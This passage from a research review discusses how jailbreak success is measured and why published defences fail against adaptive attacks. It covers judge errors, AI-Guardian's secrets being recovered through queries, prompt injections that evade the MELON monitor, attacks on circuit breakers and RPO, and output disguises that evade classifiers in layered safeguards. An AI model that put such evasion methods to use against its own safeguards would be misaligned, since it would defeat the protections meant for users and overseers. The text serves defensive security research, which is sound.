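A jailbreak success rate means little if the model was right to answer the requests. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests to match categories that AI companies' usage policies restrict. Each model answered between 31% and 52% of them on the first try without any jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. Yet Chu and colleagues had treated a success rate above 80% in that category as evidence that OpenAI's models broke that policy.

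### How judges make mistakes

The simplest way to judge success is to search an answer for stock refusal phrases and count a success if none appear. Zou and colleagues used such a list in 2023. The method needs little compute and is repeatable, but it counts gibberish, evasions and answers to a different question as successes. It can also miss a success when the answer opens with an apology and then complies.

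Three projects tried to improve on this in 2024. HarmBench, by Mazeika and colleagues, gave researchers a shared set of 400 requests, a fixed answer length and a language model trained to judge the answers. JailbreakBench, by Chao and colleagues, standardised more of the experiment and distinguished white-box, black-box and transfer attacks. StrongREJECT, by Souly and colleagues, replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a graded score:

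$$z=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

The judge sets $r$ to 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, then rates how specific ($s$) and convincing ($c$) the answer is, each from 1 to 5. A non-refusal with ratings of 4 and 3 scores 0.625. A refusal scores 0, as does an answer rated 1 on both scales.

These judges disagree a good deal when they grade the same answers. For *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 330 answers that GPT-4o mini had given to jailbreak prompts, leaving out any that contained a refusal phrase. People marked an answer as a success only if it showed an understanding of the original request and answered it completely, and 73 of the 330 (22%) met that standard. The last column below is calculated from the published error rates.

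| Judge | Share of real successes it found | Share of its "successes" that were real | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakRadar | 98.6% | 23.6% | 92% |
| HarmBench, prompted model | 80.8% | 52.7% | 34% |
| StrongREJECT | 25.7% | 69.2% | 8% |
| JailMeter | 94.5% | 93.2% | 22% |

JailbreakRadar is the later title of Chu and colleagues' study. A judge's overall accuracy can hide these problems. The HarmBench judge scored 79.7%, but a judge that counted no answer as a success would have scored 77.9%. Two of the other judges that Huang and colleagues tested found none of the real successes.

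JailMeter removes text irrelevant to the original request before judging the rest. Its lead over the other judges is probably exaggerated, because its developers also wrote the criterion that the human labels follow. A judge designed to detect partial help would be scored as wrong under that criterion even when it worked as intended. All four judges also ran on GPT-4o mini, so the test is better evidence about their instructions than about the versions their developers had validated.

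If a judge made the same mistakes everywhere, researchers could still rank models by its results. Chouldechova and colleagues show what happens when it doesn't. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $T$ the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and $F$ the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. The reported rate is then, on average,

$$T\alpha+F(1-\alpha)$$

Two models with the same true jailbreak success rate of 50% can have different reported rates, even if the judge is 80% accurate on both. If the judge counts 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed attacks on the first model as successes, the reported rate is 46%. If it counts 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed attacks on the second model as successes, the reported rate is 60%. The second model looks less safe only because the judge makes different errors on its answers.

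The choice of judge can change which model appears more vulnerable to a jailbreak. In a 2024 study by Andriushchenko and colleagues, one attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when scored by a rule-based judge. With a ChatGPT judge, it was 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

### Eight attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight known attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, using the same 50 requests each time. They scored the answers with a list of refusal phrases, a classifier trained on human preferences, and a larger Qwen3 model that followed StrongREJECT's written instructions. The table gives the average over the three target models.

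| Attack | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT's rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less-used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Repeated rewording | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Nested fiction | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Example dialogues | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

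Translation was the best attack according to two judges and the worst according to the third. Nguyen and colleagues read one set of 50 answers from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such an answer contains neither a refusal phrase nor any help, so the 96% figure is clearly wrong as a measure of harmful assistance.

It is harder to say which judge scored the other attacks correctly, because nobody had labelled the answers independently. The classifier gave nested fiction zero successes and the rubric gave it 37.3%, so neither judge is consistently stricter. The Qwen3 judge had also written the persuasive prompts, which came first under its scoring. This may reflect bias towards its own prompts, but the same model had guided PAIR's search, and PAIR did poorly.

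The ranking also changed with the number of tries. On Vicuna, repeated rewording initially beat nested fiction by 64% to 32%, but rewording was allowed up to 25 answers per request and nested fiction only one. When Nguyen and colleagues limited both attacks to five answers, nested fiction led by 66% to 16%. This change also cut rewording from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

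In a final experiment, they sent Llama 2 each of the 50 plain requests 100 times, at the default temperature of Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models. None of the judges had found a success with one try per request, but with 100 tries the success rate was 100% by the refusal-phrase list, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the rubric. One of the researchers read the responses informally and put the rate at about 42%. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that this model will keep refusing.

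Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make mistakes. If it wrongly counts 1% of failed attempts as successes, independently each time, it will report a success on 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Researchers can easily miss this if they check the judge only on single answers.

The study by Nguyen and colleagues is small. They ran the full experiment only once, claim no statistical significance, and tested three models that are far weaker than current commercial ones. The gap between 96% and 2.7% is very unlikely to be chance, but some of the smaller differences in the table could be.

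### Does a jailbroken model give correct answers?

A judge can usually tell whether a model complied, but it may lack the expertise to tell whether the instructions would work. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using questions with known answers. They made models refuse ordinary mathematics or biology questions, jailbroke the models, and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

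$$\text{tax}=\frac{\text{accuracy without refusal training}-\text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{accuracy without refusal training}}$$

Accuracy when jailbroken covers only the questions that the model answered, so refusals don't inflate the tax.

The main tests used 1,000 biosecurity questions and 1,000 school mathematics problems. Before any refusal training, Llama 3.1 70B solved 93.9% of the mathematics problems. After a PAIR jailbreak, it correctly solved only about 8% of those it answered, a tax of 91%. (The paper's abstract gives the maximum as 92%.) Many-shot jailbreaking reduced accuracy only slightly, and simply telling the model to disregard the instruction to refuse didn't reduce it at all. The loss therefore came from particular attacks, not from refusal training destroying the model's ability. Attacks with similar success rates often had very different taxes.

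Nikolić and colleagues also tested refusals that a developer had trained into a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They reworded school problems to involve bombs or drug trafficking, so that the model refused most of them. They measured its normal accuracy on versions about unicorns and potions. PAIR and TAP got answers more than 99% of the time, and the jailbreaks reduced accuracy by up to 26%. In an example from another attack, the model fully explained its solution to a problem about a smuggler's earnings but answered 7 kilograms instead of 20.

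PAIR's large "jailbreak tax", or drop in accuracy, may come partly from its repeated rewriting of the prompt. The attacker model can omit a number or alter the question, so that the target solves the wrong problem. In one version, Nikolić and colleagues told the attacker not to change the question, but their results don't show whether accuracy fell because the question was altered or because the target model was distracted.

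A 2025 study of Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters found no sign that larger models lose less performance when jailbroken. Zhu and colleagues, at Anthropic, found the opposite for Claude. Over 28 jailbreaks and five science benchmarks, the average loss was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 with its reasoning set to maximum. These losses are not directly comparable with the 2025 ones, because Zhu and colleagues scored every question in a benchmark and used the best of ten phrasings of the task for each jailbreak. Using the best phrasing is realistic for a determined attacker, but it raises the jailbroken score.

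The choice of attacks probably matters more. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks put the request into a cipher, and Opus 4.5 could decode several that Haiku 4.5 could not. A stronger model can recover an encoded question, but it can't recover a number that an attacker model has deleted. Both results may therefore be correct for the attacks used.

Jailbroken models still did worse on tasks that need several steps of reasoning. Averaged over the Claude models, jailbreaks lowered performance by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and by 12.0% on a biology test that mostly needs recall. In a preliminary test of Opus 4.6 on a longer task, a smaller set of jailbreaks lowered performance by 40% on average. But one automated attack on Anthropic's filters lowered Opus 4.6's performance on the benchmarks by only 2%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a developer shouldn't count on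 jailbreaks making a model less capable, and the evidence supports this at least for short questions.

### The same model under different instructions

Developers often deploy a model with a system prompt that gives it a role, while researchers usually test it without one. Park and colleagues' personality prompts, described earlier, could raise or lower an attack's success rate by more than 50 percentage points compared with the model's default.

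In 18 of 21 pairings of model and attack, at least one of five personality prompts made the attack more successful than it was in the default state. We would expect about the same count, 17 or 18, if the six conditions were interchangeable, because the default would then be the most successful condition in only about one pairing in six. The size of the shifts is better evidence of an effect. It is somewhat surprising that attacks built against the default state had no clear advantage there.

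Everyday roles had similar effects. Park and colleagues tested one attack on Llama-2-13B with 15 role prompts from a public collection. The attack worked on 14% of requests by default, 64% with the philosophy tutor prompt and 4% with the performance engineer prompt.

Two models with similar attack success rates by default can also differ under other prompts. By default, one attack succeeded on 88% of requests to Llama 3 8B and 90% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B. Under the five personality prompts, its success rate ranged from 72% to 84% on Llama 3 8B and from 38% to 86% on Llama 3.1 8B. The study tested seven older open-weight models with only 50 requests per condition, so it is unclear how much current commercial models vary in this way.

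### What a study has to state

A single working jailbreak is enough to prove that a weakness exists, and developers can fix it without knowing any success rate. Comparing rates takes more information. Combining the recommendations of Chouldechova, Maple, Nguyen and their colleagues with Park and colleagues' finding, a study should state:

- the full list of requests, and the policy under which an answer to each would be a violation
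- the exact model version, its sampling settings, its system prompt and the filters that were running
- what the attacker could see and change, and which variants of the attack the researchers ran, with the best, average and combined results
- the number of answers per request, the rule for stopping, and the result of sending the plain request equally often
- the definition of success, any score threshold, and the judge's error rates against human labels for each model and each attack
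- how much the result varies when the researchers repeat the whole experiment

Two success rates are comparable if they were measured under the same conditions, except for the one under study. Luo and Han's 60% for Claude Sonnet 4 and Franco's 3.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 are not comparable, because the two studies used different requests and attacks and allowed different numbers of attempts. Opus 4.8 may well be more robust, but these figures don't show that it is 20 times harder to jailbreak.

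## Why do published defences fail once attackers adapt to them?

Papers that propose a defence usually report how much it lowers the success rate of some set of attacks, so the result depends on the attacks as much as on the defence. AI-Guardian, a 2023 defence for image classifiers, stopped nearly every attack its designers tried, but very few of the attacks that an outsider then built specifically to beat it.

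### How AI-Guardian worked

*AI-Guardian* (Zhu, Zhang and Chen, 2023) reported that its defence cut the success rate of adversarial images from 97.3% to 3.2%, while lowering accuracy on ordinary images by only 0.9% and slowing predictions by 0.36%. The paper appeared at IEEE S&P, a leading computer security conference.

AI-Guardian covers part of each picture with a fixed pattern before classifying it, and it also scrambles the labels:

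$$g(x)=\pi^{-1}\big(f(M\odot x+(1-M)\odot Z)\big)$$

- $x$ is the image, $f$ is the underlying classifier and $g$ is the defended system.
- $M$ is the mask, which has a 1 for every pixel that stays visible and a 0 for every pixel that the pattern covers ($\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel).
- $Z$ is the pattern.
- $\pi$ is a permutation that swaps the labels around, and $\pi^{-1}$ swaps them back.

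Suppose $\pi$ turns "3" into "7". The designers train $f$ to label an ordinary picture of a three "3", and to label the same picture "7" when it carries the pattern. The defended system adds the pattern, gets "7" and translates it back to "3". An attacker who has $f$ can easily find small changes that make it mislabel the ordinary picture. But the defended system adds the pattern before it runs $f$. The pattern covers some of the attacker's changes, and $f$ has learned to treat pictures with the pattern differently, so the attack usually fails.

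In this threat model, the attacker can compute gradients through $f$, send images to the defended system and see its score for every label. Only the mask, the pattern and the permutation are secret. The designers acknowledged that the defence depended on keeping them secret, but argued that an attacker would have to hack the server to get them.

### Why answering queries leaked the secret

Carlini recovered all three secrets without hacking anything.

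An attacker can work out which pixels the mask covers because a covered pixel can't affect the scores. If changing one pixel leaves every score exactly the same, the mask must cover that pixel. Checking every pixel in a 28 by 28 image of a handwritten digit takes 785 queries.

An attacker can recover the permutation from $f$ itself, without any queries. $f$ has been trained to label a picture of a three "3" without the pattern and "7" with it. This makes the picture easier to push towards "7" than towards any other wrong label, so the attacker can try every pair of labels to see which changes are easiest.

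The attacker now needs only the pattern. They build a copy of the defended system with a guessed pattern and adjust the guess until the copy gives the same scores as the original. Each answer contains ten scores, so about 78 answers are enough to work out 784 pixel values, and the attacker already has 785 answers from the search for the mask.

AI-Guardian, a defence for image classifiers, relies on keeping certain secrets from the attacker. Carlini trained 100 models with different random secrets and recovered the secrets every time. An attacker who knows them can run an ordinary gradient attack on the defended system. Carlini attacked the designers' own models, changing no pixel value by more than 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 92% of attacks, the model gave the wrong label he had chosen, and its accuracy on the attacked images was 0%. Robustness fell from a claimed 98% to 8%, and AI-Guardian's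 designers accepted that the attack works.

GPT-4 wrote the attack code from Carlini's instructions in English. It was good at routine programming and often handled vague instructions, though he sometimes fixed bugs by hand. It also wrote working code, without objecting, for several of his ideas that turned out to be bad. Carlini thought he could have written everything faster himself. The experiment showed that a 2023 model could write code for an expert, but it did not show that the model could find the weakness in a defence.

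### The warning sign

Carlini chose AI-Guardian partly because its published results looked wrong. Its designers had reported that attacks succeeded at most 30% of the time even when every pixel value could change by 2.0. Pixel values only run from 0 to 1, so an attacker could replace a picture of a three with a picture of an eight. A working attack should therefore succeed every time, and the failure of a faulty one is no evidence that the defence is strong.

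Other results had the same problem. One attack on handwritten digits succeeded 20% of the time when pixels could change by up to 0.75, but less than 10% of the time when the limit was 1.0. A higher limit can't make a competent attacker do worse, because every change allowed under the lower limit is still allowed.

The designers had checked that existing methods for finding hidden triggers could not recover theirs, but those methods were not written to attack AI-Guardian. They had not tried to extract the secret through queries. A defence that has faced only attacks that ignore it has not really faced a test. If researchers try a set $\mathcal{T}$ of attacks on a defence $D$, then

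$$\max_{A\in\mathcal{T}}\mathrm{ASR}(A,D)\;\le\;\max_{\text{all }A}\mathrm{ASR}(A,D)$$

A paper reports the success rate of the attacks it tested, which is a lower bound on the worst-case rate a defender needs to know. A reported rate of 2% means the worst case is at least 2%, and it could be 100%.

Many defences against adversarial images had already failed this way. Carlini and Wagner broke ten methods for detecting adversarial images in 2017, and other teams later broke eight, nine or thirteen defences in a single paper. A common flaw was the obfuscated gradient, in which a random or abrupt step in the defence made the gradient useless to attackers. Standard attacks then failed even though adversarial examples still existed. Attackers found those examples by replacing the abrupt step with a smooth approximation, or by averaging over the randomness. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and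 colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed image defences that later work showed to be ineffective. Adversarial training and defences with a mathematical guarantee against small changes (certified defences) have lasted better, but both make a classifier less accurate on ordinary images.

### Rewriting or randomly changing the prompt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that language model researchers have largely forgotten this lesson. Most papers test a new defence on a fixed collection of old jailbreaks, or run an attack such as GCG without adapting it to the defence. Perplexity filters and defences that alter the prompt before the model reads it can look strong in such tests.

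Changing a few characters in a GCG suffix usually stops it working. SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues proposed in 2023, makes several copies of each prompt, changes random characters in each copy, runs the model on all of them and follows the majority. Robey and colleagues reported that this reduced GCG's success rate to below 1% on several models, and that a version of GCG adapted to the defence did not defeat it. Jain and colleagues had another model paraphrase the prompt, which also removes a nonsense suffix.

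Majority voting makes the more likely outcome for a single copy even more likely. If the defence uses 11 copies and a jailbreak survives the random changes in each with probability 20%, independently of the others, it succeeds in a majority of copies only about 1.2% of the time. At 70% per copy, it does so about 92% of the time, so voting helps the attacker. An adaptive attacker therefore looks for wording that still works with typing errors. Ordinary prose may work because a role-play scene or a claim of expertise doesn't depend on exact characters, and it also survives paraphrasing. However, Nasr and colleagues did not test a random-perturbation defence, and this argument is weaker evidence than a successful attack would be.

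Nasr and colleagues tested RPO (robust prompt optimisation), which adds a protective text to every prompt. Its designers use gradients to find a text that makes the model refuse a collection of attacks, much as GCG uses them to find a text that makes the model comply. They reported in 2024 that RPO reduced the attack success rate to 6% on GPT-4 and 0% on Llama 2. Nasr and colleagues reached success rates of 98% with an attacker model that they trained against the defence, and 96% with GCG. One of the successful prompts used an ordinary fictional frame. The same kinds of attack worked with and without RPO, which suggests that the protective text had blocked little more than particular prompts.

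### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers attack a model during training and teach it the right answer to each attack. For images, the goal is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

where $y$ is the correct label and $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the image. The inner maximum finds the worst small change for the current model, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to withstand it. Because the model changes after every step, training needs fresh attacks all the time. According to Nasr and colleagues, only this version has produced meaningful robustness for images, and only against the kind of change used in training. Models trained on a fixed stock of attacks quickly fail against new ones.

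The inner maximum in adversarial training is much harder to compute for text. No $\epsilon$ limits the prompt, and a standard GCG search runs the model about 250,000 times to build one suffix. Developers therefore train on the attacks they have enough compute to generate and hope the model generalises to others.

In 2024 Mazeika and colleagues, who created HarmBench, trained a model called R2D2 on GCG suffixes that they kept updating as the model changed. R2D2 resisted GCG well, but Andriushchenko and colleagues then jailbroke it on 100% of the requests they tried, by their judge's count, using prompts tailored to it. It was especially vulnerable to prompts containing worked examples, which its adversarial training had not covered.

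Two defences that train models to resist prompt injections failed in the same way. MetaSecAlign let through 2% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which an assistant reads material that an attacker may have altered. Nasr and colleagues raised this to 96% with an automated search. They also tested StruQ, which trains a model to ignore instructions that appear in data. Their trained attacker got past it in every case they tried, mostly by writing text that looked like the developer's own instructions.

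### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers, which Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced in 2024, are meant to avoid this dependence on known attacks. Whatever prompt an attacker uses, the model still has to produce the harmful answer, so the defence targets the activations that go with such answers. The developers retrain the model with two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}}=\max\big(0,\;\cos(h_{\text{old}},h_{\text{new}})\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}}=\lVert h_{\text{old}}-h_{\text{new}}\rVert_2$$

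Here $h_{\text{old}}$ is an activation in the original model and $h_{\text{new}}$ is the activation for the same text in the retrained model. On harmless text, the loss is lowest when the activation doesn't change. On harmful text, the loss falls to zero once the new activation is perpendicular to the old one. For example, an activation with only two numbers, $(3,4)$, could become $(4,-3)$. The later layers then receive activations they can't use to continue the answer, and the output breaks down.

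This should work even after the model has begun to comply, whereas ordinary safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response. Zou, Phan and colleagues reported that retrained models withstood powerful attacks not included in their training, with little loss of ability.

Circuit breakers stopped protecting the model when Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker model on the defended system's responses, reaching a 100% success rate on HarmBench requests. The researchers group circuit breakers with adversarial training, which is a little unfair because the method was designed not to rely on particular attacks. But its developers still have to choose examples of harmful text, and the retrained model learns to break down when its activations resemble the ones those examples produce. The defence plausibly failed because the attacker found prompts that lead to harmful answers through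 other activations. Zhao and colleagues' results make this more likely, since persuasive rewrites often left a model's activations looking harmless.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Only two of the 12, RPO and circuit breakers, were jailbreak defences. The other ten were for prompt injection, so the study is stronger evidence about published defences in general than about jailbreak defences.

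Nasr and colleagues describe every attack as a loop in which the attacker proposes a prompt, scores the result, keeps the best candidates and revises them. They used four versions of this loop:

- GCG, which they ran only against RPO because they consider gradient attacks on text unreliable.
- Reinforcement learning, in which an attacker model's weights change according to how well its prompts score.
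- An evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrites the most promising prompts so far.
- A competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 human participants.

The table shows the search results for two of the four models tested on AgentDojo tasks. "Fixed" is the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
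|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks the trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (runs the model twice) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

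The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a researcher who used only that attack would have measured a 0% success rate with each of the seven defences and with none. Against the search, Spotlighting and PIGuard gave GPT-5 Mini partial protection. However, PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant completed, from 72% to 54% on GPT-5 Mini and from 74% to 39% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

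MELON shows what adaptation involves. It runs the assistant normally, then runs it again with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise the material. If the assistant takes the same action both times, such as sending an email, the instruction probably came from the material, and MELON raises an alarm. The search succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B when the attacker knew nothing about the defence. After the researchers described the defence to the attacker, it learned to write injections that took effect only when the assistant was not summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%. Like AI-Guardian, MELON relied on keeping something secret from the attacker.

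Human participants were the most successful attackers. People and the search both attempted 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on each, while the search succeeded on 69%. The comparison favours the humans because it pools the attempts of hundreds of people but includes only one run of the search. Only three people attempted all 29. One succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Still, a defence has to withstand the best attacker, and for now an evaluation without skilled humans is likely to miss attacks. The competition covered only prompt injection, so it doesn't show how much people would add against RPO or circuit breakers.

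### Do unlimited attempts overstate the risk?

Nasr and colleagues put no limit on the attacker's computing power because they wanted to know whether an attacker could beat a defence, however much computation it took. They follow the convention in computer security that the attacker knows the design and has ample resources. In their view, a defence is not secure if an attacker can break it with a day of computation on a cluster of graphics processors.

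Defenders can reply that real attackers can't send unlimited queries, because they pay for them and a provider may notice someone who sends hundreds of suspicious prompts. Luo and Han therefore allowed between 5 and 80 queries per request, depending on the type of attack, when they tested 15 defences against 19 attacks from earlier papers. No single defence was best everywhere, but they found combinations that blocked many attacks with little loss of usefulness. This is a reasonable test of protection against people who copy jailbreaks from the Internet. It is less informative about a determined attacker, since the attacks were not designed to beat these combinations.

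*AgentDyn* (2026), a study of prompt injection, concludes that attacks now lag behind defences. Its hand-written adaptive attacks succeeded only 2.1% of the time on GPT-5 mini, 3.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.6% on GPT-5.1. But Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded 75% of the time on GPT-5 mini with no added defence. The studies used different tasks, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but the large gap suggests that stronger attacks would also have raised *AgentDyn*'s figures.

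The objection about unlimited attempts also fits some results better than others. The search could use up to 800 queries per task, but its successful runs typically needed between 14 and 46 against the defended versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the median on GPT-5 Mini was at most 110. Most of these defences therefore failed against an attacker with fairly modest resources. Defeating circuit breakers took a specially trained attacker model, which requires far more resources.

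A task counted as broken if any human attacker succeeded, but most individual submissions failed. Against defended models, the share that worked ranged from about 0% to 44%, depending on the model and the defence. A provider that can suspend users after a few failed attempts would stop many of these people. But once somebody finds a universal jailbreak, others can copy it without repeating the search. Making jailbreaks harder to find therefore protects better against those that work on one request than against those that work on many.

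Nasr and colleagues accept that imperfect filters have some value because they stop unskilled attackers. The classifiers that companies run around their own models (see the next section) are useful partly for the same reason.

### Can a model break a defence without help?

If language models could break defences by themselves, any research team could run an adaptive attack on its defence before publishing, and any attacker could run one too. *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether they can break image defences. An agent, meaning a language model that can run programs and act on the results, receives a defence's code and 1,000 images. It has to write an attack that reduces the defended classifier's accuracy to below half its normal level.

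*AutoAdvExBench* contains 75 defences. Carlini, Rando and colleagues started from more than 600,000 papers and ended with 51 implementations they could still run. They added 24 published defences that had been rewritten for a course on adversarial robustness to make them easy to study. The newest scores come from the conference version, published in July 2025.

| Attacker | Course versions broken | Real research code broken |
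|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The course versions use the same ideas as published defences, so the gap between the columns comes mostly from messy code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real implementations running in a usable form and obtained gradients for 22. A simple one-step attack worked on 13, and a full attack worked on 11. No model in the preprint broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

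Attacks on some of the defences had already been published, and may have been in the models' training data. This probably made little difference, since giving a model the earlier attack paper did not help it much. A successful attack in the benchmark also doesn't prove that a defence is worthless, because the researchers sometimes ran simplified versions of the defences.

The project's public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models have become much better at programming since its release, so 37% is probably far below what the leading models of late 2026 could achieve.

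More recently, in *Claudini* (2026), AI agents repeatedly modified and tested algorithms for attacking language models. The resulting white-box attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods on jailbreak and prompt-injection benchmarks, and some also worked on models and tasks they weren't developed for. The agents had a clear score to improve, which made their problem easier than analysing an unfamiliar defence. *Claudini* proposes that any new defence should at least withstand such agents. That would be a higher standard than most of the defences in this section originally met, and testing against agents would be much cheaper than running a competition with 500 people.

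## What protects deployed models, and what does the protection cost?

Researchers usually test one defence at a time, but companies that sell access to a model protect it with several. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes these safeguards in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) as complementary layers, each with known gaps. The safeguards use computing power and block some harmless requests.

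### The layers in order

A provider's first protection is to limit who may use a model. It may offer a less restricted version to people whose identity and purpose it has checked, such as medical researchers who need to discuss pathogens. A verified user can still misuse the model, and if the checks are weak, someone the provider has banned can open another account.

An input classifier reads the user's message before the model answers. A developer can build one by giving an ordinary language model written instructions or by training a model for the task. Training takes longer but makes each check faster and cheaper. Input classifiers catch harmful requests that are stated openly or disguised in familiar ways. An attacker may get past them by splitting a task into harmless-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts.

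If the message passes, the model's own safety training may still lead it to refuse. Some developers also train reasoning models to consider a written policy before they answer, a method OpenAI calls deliberative alignment. Safety training needs no separate program, but jailbreaks exploit its weaknesses, which earlier sections described. Developers who patch those weaknesses can overcorrect and make the model refuse ordinary medical questions.

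An activation monitor checks a model's internal activations while the model runs. The usual kind is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activations by a learned weight and adds up the results. Probes take almost no compute to run and sometimes detect harm in text that looks innocent. But developers generally have to retrain them for each new version of the model, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that they may fail on examples more complex than those in their training data.

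An output classifier checks the answer, often as the model writes it, and can stop the model partway. An attacker who has bypassed the model's own safeguards still has to get the harmful content past the classifier. The classifier's main weakness is disguised answers. For example, a customer could tell the bookshop assistant to refer to each suspect by the name of a flower. A classifier that receives only "it was the tulip" cannot detect that the assistant has named the murderer.

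After the conversation, the provider can search its logs for patterns that no single message reveals, and its staff can read conversations that a classifier flagged. People are slow but may judge ambiguous cases better than classifiers. Their review comes too late to prevent the first harmful answer, though it can lead to a ban or, in severe cases, a report to the police. Reviewing conversations also requires keeping records of what users write, which many businesses dislike. Anthropic plans to let business customers keep these records in cloud storage that they control.

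### How much does a second layer add?

Suppose two layers each miss 5% of attacks. The share that gets past both is

$$P(\text{both miss})=P(\text{first misses})\times P(\text{second misses}\mid\text{first misses})$$

If two layers each miss 5% of attacks and their failures are independent, 0.25% of attacks get past both. If the second layer misses every attack that the first one misses, 5% get through and the second layer adds nothing. If it misses 40% of them, 2% get through. Testing each layer separately would give the same 5% miss rate in all three cases, so developers have to test them together. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because attackers look for prompts that beat both layers.

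Mistakes on harmless requests also accumulate. If either of two layers can block a request, and each wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones, together they block between 1% and 2% of them.

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless ones. For ten million requests, the numbers are:

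| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged | 99 | about 10,000 |

Only 99 of about 10,100 flags, or roughly 1%, are correct. A provider that banned every flagged user would ban about a hundred innocent people for each guilty one. This is a good reason to send flagged requests to a second, more careful check. If that check keeps 99% of the harmful requests and clears 99% of the false alarms, 98 harmful and 100 harmless requests remain flagged, so about half the flags are correct. The improvement is smaller if the second check tends to wrongly flag the same harmless requests as the first.

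### Training a classifier from written rules

The best-documented safeguards of this kind protect Anthropic's Claude models. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content. Explaining school chemistry is permitted, for example, and helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is not. They turned these rules into training data in four steps:

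1. A language model without refusal training writes requests covering every category on the list, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Software translates and paraphrases the examples, and adds known jailbreak techniques to some of them.
4. A model that has read descriptions of known jailbreaks invents further attacks.

The researchers then trained an input classifier and an output classifier on this material, along with harmless text from contractors. When the rules change, a developer can generate new data and retrain the classifiers. The list of permitted content matters as much as the list of prohibited content, because without it the classifiers block too many harmless requests about the same subjects.

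The output classifier estimates, after every token, whether the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. If $p_j$ is the estimate after $j$ tokens, the later part of training uses the highest estimate so far:

$$\hat p_k=\max_{j\le k}p_j$$

This matches how the classifier works in use. The program stops the answer once an estimate exceeds the threshold, and a lower estimate later can't undo that.

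### The first red-teaming test

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and estimate that 183 actively took part. Participants were offered up to $15,000 to find one technique that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They knew how the system was built, and for most of the programme they could submit a second attempt after learning which of their answers had passed. An answer passed if it contained at least half as much of the relevant detail as an unrestricted model's answer.

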